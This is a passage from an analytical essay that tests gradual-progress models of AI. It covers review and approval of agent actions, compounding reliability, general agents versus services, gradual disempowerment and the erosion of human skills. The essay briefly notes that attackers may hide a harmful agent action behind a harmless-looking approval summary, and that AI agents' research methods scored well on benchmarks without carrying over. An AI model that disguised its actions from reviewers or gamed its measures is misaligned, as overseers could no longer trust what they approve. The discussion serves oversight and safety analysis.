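*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests testing human reviewers by inserting known mistakes into an agent's output and recording which ones they miss. If the contract team planted one error a week, its lawyers would see about 50 a year instead of one. If they caught 35, the team could estimate that its review finds roughly 70 per cent of such errors, give or take 13 points. Someone would have to remove the missed errors before the contracts go out.

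There is some evidence that this also sharpens attention. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people on a medical labelling platform classified cell images, 20 per cent of them cancerous. They received feedback on a separate set of images mixed in with the rest. When 50 per cent of the feedback images were cancerous instead of 20 per cent, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images. They also raised more false alarms, which in the contract team would take up the senior lawyers' time.

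Asking people to make fewer and clearer decisions would also help. The Singapore Consensus lists reviewing a plan before the agent starts, flagging irreversible actions, and having agents report their uncertainty. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action. Users may reject a plan because they want something else, but they are evidently reading it.

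Anthropic also estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If agents asked for approval only before those actions, a person who now gets 125 requests would get about one. However, Anthropic used Claude to make the estimate, and some actions that look reversible will not be. The remaining request must also describe the action accurately, because, as the Singapore Consensus notes, attackers may learn to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. For the contract team, the request would best come just before amendments go to the supplier, and show the changed clauses beside the passages they are based on.

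## Where models of gradual accumulation fail

Any account of AI progress as a sum of small, separately deployed improvements must assume that small improvements have small effects, that capability divides into separate services, that developers learn how to build it mostly from watching people use it, that change leaves people time to adjust, and that gains last. Each assumption holds only in some cases. When one fails, progress can be faster, slower, or harder to correct than the account predicts.

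### Small improvements with large effects

Suppose an agent must get all 20 steps of a job right. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it completes the job with probability *p*²⁰.

| Reliability per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 36% |
| 99% | 10 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 98% |

This can abruptly change what a firm is willing to delegate. Suppose an agent prepares supplier contracts in 20 steps, a senior lawyer's 2-hour review catches every error, and each error that gets through leads to 40 hours of negotiation. If the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, skipping the review would lose the firm an average of 7.3 hours per contract, so the review is worth doing. At 99.9 per cent, skipping it would lose only 0.8 hours, so the review is no longer worthwhile. Senior review had limited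 the team to 20 contracts a week. Without it, the other staff could finish 44, at 3.6 hours each. Output more than doubles, although reliability at each step has risen by less than one percentage point.

Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent means making a tenth as many errors, so it is not really a small improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably has been a major barrier to useful agents. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they have since co-written a paper that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged. Agents can also correct themselves. If an agent that gets 95 per cent of steps right notices and repairs half its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 97.5 per cent, and it completes 60 per cent of jobs instead of 36. The rise in completed jobs then starts earlier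 and is less steep.

The company also has to find out that the agent has improved. To show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 2 per cent of contracts go wrong, it needs about 150 contracts in a row without an error, which is seven and a half weeks of work for this team. That delay is short, but liability rules could hold the company back for much longer.

AI progress looks steady on some published measures and abrupt on others. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the rate since 2024. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent with extra memory, but that memory does not explain the jump, because the 0.5 and 62.7 per cent scores come from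 comparable harnesses.

Part of the difference comes from the scales. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks, so a leap on one barely moves it. The index is good evidence about the general pace of progress, but it can hide a sudden gain in the one ability a firm needs. A percentage score can instead make steady progress look sudden, because a model can improve a great deal while still failing almost every task, and then gain many points from a similar improvement.

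Statisticians often deal with this by using the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches out scores near 0 and 100 per cent. The ARC-AGI-3 scores correspond to log-odds of −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent, and 0.5 in September. The log-odds therefore rose by roughly 1 a month in both periods, so the jump becomes close to a straight line. Three results from two developers can't establish a steady trend, but they do show that a jump in the percentage need not come from a jump in the underlying ability. The percentage still matters to a firm that needs an agent to succeed most of the time.

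Smooth progress can still be very fast. Members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to transform the world within years, but the project's model has no discontinuities. The project compares its forecast with the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the next. When reliability compounds, useful capability arrives faster than the average trend suggests, and people get less warning.

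### Separate services or one general model

In Drexler's model, progress consists of adding services. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the model, *AI Services (CAIS)*, contrasts a service, which uses bounded resources and time, with a general agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period.

Critics doubted early on that services could compete with such agents. In 2016, before Drexler's report, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so its owner loses business to rivals whose systems act by themselves. He added that agents may also become more capable, because they can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run next and when to think for longer. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly argued in *Comments on CAIS* in January 2019 that general agents could outcompete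 a collection of narrower systems.

Assembling services may be hard when the parts of a task depend on each other, as in a contract negotiation. Suppose a supplier offers a lower price in return for a longer notice period. The right wording for the price clause now depends on the notice clause, and vice versa, and both depend on what the company said in last week's call. Separate services for extraction, pricing and drafting would have to keep passing this information to each other, whereas a single agent handling the whole negotiation would already have it.

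Drexler accepted part of the criticism in 2023. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that a general agent would be far more complicated to build than a set of services, though he did not consider this decisive. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought, and he expected people to build them.

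Drexler kept the rest of his view because general ability also makes specialisation easier. A developer can give a general model a narrow role through extra training or instructions, so a firm can use general technology and still divide its work into bounded tasks. He considers dividing work this way safer than relying on one powerful agent, and knows of no persuasive argument that such an agent would be more valuable.

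Developments since then partly support both sides. Today's harnesses fit Drexler's reply well, since a folder of instructions is enough to turn a general model into a specialist in one kind of contract. His Future of Humanity Institute report also denied that self-transforming agents have a natural role in improving AI. So far, the agents that speed up research at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly write code and run experiments for the next model, and do not rewrite themselves.

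But the products have become more like agents, as the critics expected. Anthropic says its staff used chatbots between 2023 and 2025 to write snippets of code, which they copied into their own files. In 2025 and 2026 they used agents that could write and edit entire files. Nobody had to build a separate service for each new programming task.

People disagree about how much specialised software a general model still needs. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of social media recommendation systems, whose models have become increasingly general, while the rest of the product can still run to about a million lines of code. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, calls this out of date, partly because Claude Code has written about 90 per cent of its own code. That is good evidence that people write less of the surrounding software by hand, but not that products can do without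 it.

When many services share one model, a single training run can improve all of them, which is faster than improving each service separately. The services can also fail together. Suppose 100 services each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault after an update. If each has its own model, about one will fail and the other 99 will keep working. If they share a model and the fault is in the model, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fail at once. The average number of failures is the same, but the shared fault is much harder to correct because there may be nothing else to switch to.

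### What developers can learn without customers

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of a lesson that could be learned only through deployment is a tool that the software company Epic developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so it was partly predicting something doctors already knew. Improving its score on the same records would not have revealed this mistake.

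Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers may have to repeat the cycle of use and correction in each industry, and, for complex work, in each organisation, because so much knowledge is unwritten. Privacy rules can stop developers from pooling what they learn.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies a similar argument to AI that improves itself. It relies on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. Reed argues that an isolated AI improving itself against benchmarks would seem to approach superintelligence while getting better only at the benchmarks. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents as researchers fits this to some extent, since the agents' method scored very well but did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

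The AI Futures Project replies that the supposed speed limit is only a limit on *data efficiency*, the amount a system learns from each example. Self-driving cars took two decades, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. The group sees no reason why AI should stay less efficient than people or stop at their level. The comparison is a little unfair because a teenager has already spent some 16 years learning how objects and people move, but an AI could also learn most of what it needs before it starts on a particular job.

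Better data efficiency would shorten the time it takes to collect enough cases, but not the time it takes for their outcomes to appear. Suppose a model needs the outcomes of 10,000 contracts to judge liability clauses well, the available firms sign 1,000 a year, and a dispute takes two years to appear. The model then needs 12 years. If it learns ten times as much from each contract, it needs 1,000 contracts and three years. If it learns a hundred times as much, it still needs just over two years.

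Developers can also sometimes learn from the world without having customers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Earlier methods had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy, and AlphaFold reached about 90. Its developers achieved this without first releasing it and learning from its users, but they needed the protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. A field without such data would have to collect it, which might take as long as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

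AI research has fewer of these delays. The AI Futures Project points out that AI laboratories are not heavily regulated, their staff are skilled at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from using their latest models immediately. The Hugging Face incident suggests that a model's hacking ability can also become dangerous before any customer has used the model.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the best available answer to this. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that AI which improves its own design would lead to superintelligence, because the external obstacles would remain. They add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This second claim is defensible if deployment includes use inside a laboratory. But the early stages of deployment then take place where customers, professional codes and product regulators do little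 to slow them, so the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on apply least to AI's own developers.

Their essay also made two testable predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, these predictions are already false or soon will be. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The result is striking but doesn't cleanly test the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out about an earlier study.

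The assumption that capability comes from deployment fails mainly where a program can check the answer or good data already exist. Progress there can be faster than the gradual account predicts, and outsiders may learn of it late. The assumption is still a good one for work whose results take years to appear.

### Many sensible handovers

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that the long chain of events between a new capability and its effects on society is reassuring because it gives people many opportunities to intervene. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any before it. If so, the experience of adapting to electricity may be a poor guide to adapting to AI, however much time people have.

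Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop a more specific worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small decisions to let AI do the work, without any AI ever seizing power. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
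2. As AI becomes better or cheaper at this work, each institution has a reason to use it, and those that refuse fall behind their competitors.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to respond to them, so strikes, consumer choices and even votes lose some of their force.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Whoever gains economic power can influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to use politics to change the economy.
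5. People may eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process.

As in the 20-step job, small losses compound. If each of 20 handovers leaves people with 95 per cent of the influence they had before, they end up with 36 per cent. Nobody can measure influence this precisely, and some handovers may increase it. But even if each handover is approved on its merits, the total loss of influence may be unacceptable.

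Critics can dispute the second step by denying that out-of-control AI would win in the market. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. More and more human work would then consist of telling AI what to do and overseeing it. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, known for caution, has done better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks and left the business. Where competition does reward carelessness, regulators can make companies pay for the harm, as they have in other industries.

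This answers the danger of accidents well, but it does not fully answer the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. A car crash is visible, and people know which company to blame. In gradual disempowerment, the AI may do each job well, so the market has no failure to punish. A government office that replaces its clerks with reliable software becomes cheaper and faster. Citizens may welcome the change, but the loss is that the government now depends on fewer of them.

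Another reply rejects the first step, that AI would make people unnecessary. The economist Alex Imas, whom *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites, expects people to spend a growing share of their money on things they value because a person provided them. Many workers would then still have something to sell. *AI is Not Normal Technology* questions whether this demand would protect everyone, since tastes can change and poorer countries could still suffer badly. The demand would also do little to protect people's political influence, because a government that can fund and staff itself without most of its citizens does not need their labour, even if other people still buy it.

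People would also keep their property and their votes, and loyal AI advisers could help them notice what was happening and organise against it. This may be the most hopeful reply, but it requires people to act while their votes still count, and to have advisers that are in fact loyal to them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible process that nobody has observed in full. The contract team illustrates a small version of it, in which a series of reasonable handovers left a senior lawyer reluctant to switch the tool off. A state that no longer needs its citizens would be a far more extreme outcome. If the argument is right, such handovers leave the pace of AI progress unchanged but make its results harder to correct, because people can reverse any single handover more easily than all of them together.

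### Gains that wear out

Skills, training data and harnesses all lose value over time. If the loss is steady, capability levels off, as in the equations of Ansari and colleagues and of Catrinescu. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) describes a worse possibility, in which people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems collapses beyond a certain level of AI use and may not return even if they give up the AI.

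Battu calls this ability *adaptive capacity*, *z*, and measures it from 0 to 1. People maintain it through exploration, *s*, which means diagnosing problems themselves, trying alternatives and correcting their own errors. AI use, *a*, also runs from 0 to 1. It changes exploration according to

*s* = *s*₀ − α*a*,

where *s*₀ is the amount of exploration without AI and α is the amount that full use of AI would replace. In the version that Battu uses for illustration, capacity changes at the rate

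d*z*/d*t* = η*sz*²(1 − *z*) − ρ(1 − *s*)*z*.

The first term is what people gain from exploring, and the second is what they lose when they don't. η sets the speed of the gain and ρ the speed of the loss. The *z*² matters because it means people learn much more from exploring when those around them already have a lot of expertise. A junior lawyer who puzzles over an old lease learns faster if a colleague can explain where she went wrong.

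Because of *z*², there is a tipping level. Above it, capacity moves towards a stable high level, and below it, capacity shrinks towards zero. With Battu's illustrative values (η = 4, ρ = 1, *s*₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.6), the two levels are:

| AI use | Stable high level | Tipping level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | None | None |

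Raising AI use from zero to 0.3 lowers the high level of capacity by only 0.09, but raising it from 0.58 to 0.6 removes that level altogether, and capacity then falls towards zero wherever it starts. A firm that had increased its use in small steps would have seen only moderate losses before the last step.

Capacity matters most when something changes. The contract team could go on handling ordinary contracts well until a new law forced it to rethink its methods. In Battu's theory, the rate at which an organisation escapes from an outdated routine is roughly proportional to e^(−*B*/*z*), where *B* is the difficulty of the change and *z* is the organisation's capacity. If capacity falls from 1 to 0.5, a change with *B* = 1 becomes about 2.7 times less likely in any short period, and one with *B* = 3 becomes about 20 times less likely.

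The collapse can also persist after its cause is removed, which Battu calls hysteresis. With these values, however, only a nearly complete loss is permanent. If the firm stops using AI altogether, capacity recovers as long as it is still above 0.05. If the firm only cuts its use to 0.5, capacity has to be above 0.29, so a partial cut could fail where stopping completely would work. If capacity is too low to recover through reduced AI use, the firm would have to rebuild it directly, through apprenticeships, retraining or protected time for working without AI.

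Battu also argues that firms may adopt too much AI even if they understand the risk. A firm gets the immediate gain from using AI, but other firms share the loss when fewer people can teach the next generation or solve new problems.

This is theory, and Battu did not estimate the numbers from data. The collapse depends on assuming that expertise is harder to rebuild when little of it is left. If *z* has an exponent below 1 instead of 2, capacity recovers smoothly and there is no trap. The assumption is plausible for a law firm that has lost all its senior lawyers, but less so for a single doctor who can study and practise elsewhere. The experienced Norwegian doctors found about as many growths after using AI as before, which shows no sign of a collapse, but their task was familiar and the theory mainly concerns unfamiliar ones.

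α could also be negative. An AI tool that asks users for their own diagnosis first, or gives them competing explanations to judge, could increase exploration, and using it would then raise capacity. The mathematics students who received hints instead of solutions avoided the loss that other students suffered in the later exam, which is some evidence that design matters in this way.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) finds a tipping point in a different model of people's dependence on AI. In one set of simulations, raising AI capability from 0.85 to 0.90 lowers the level at which human ability settles from about 0.55 to about 0.10. With a 15 per cent crisis rate, ability settles near 0.60 even at the higher AI capability. These numbers are also only illustrations. Two theories that predict a tipping point don't count as two pieces of evidence for one, because their assumptions alone can produce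 that prediction.

If the tipping point exists, it slows long-run progress, because people lose the ability to find new methods, and it makes mistakes much harder to correct. Battu proposes an experiment to test for it. Researchers would bring groups to the same level of AI use by different routes, with some groups using AI heavily for a long time before cutting back, and then give them all unfamiliar problems. If the groups did equally well, only their current use would matter and the theory would be unnecessary. If the former heavy users did worse, and retraining closed the gap, firms would have a reason to limit their use of AI before they saw any harm.
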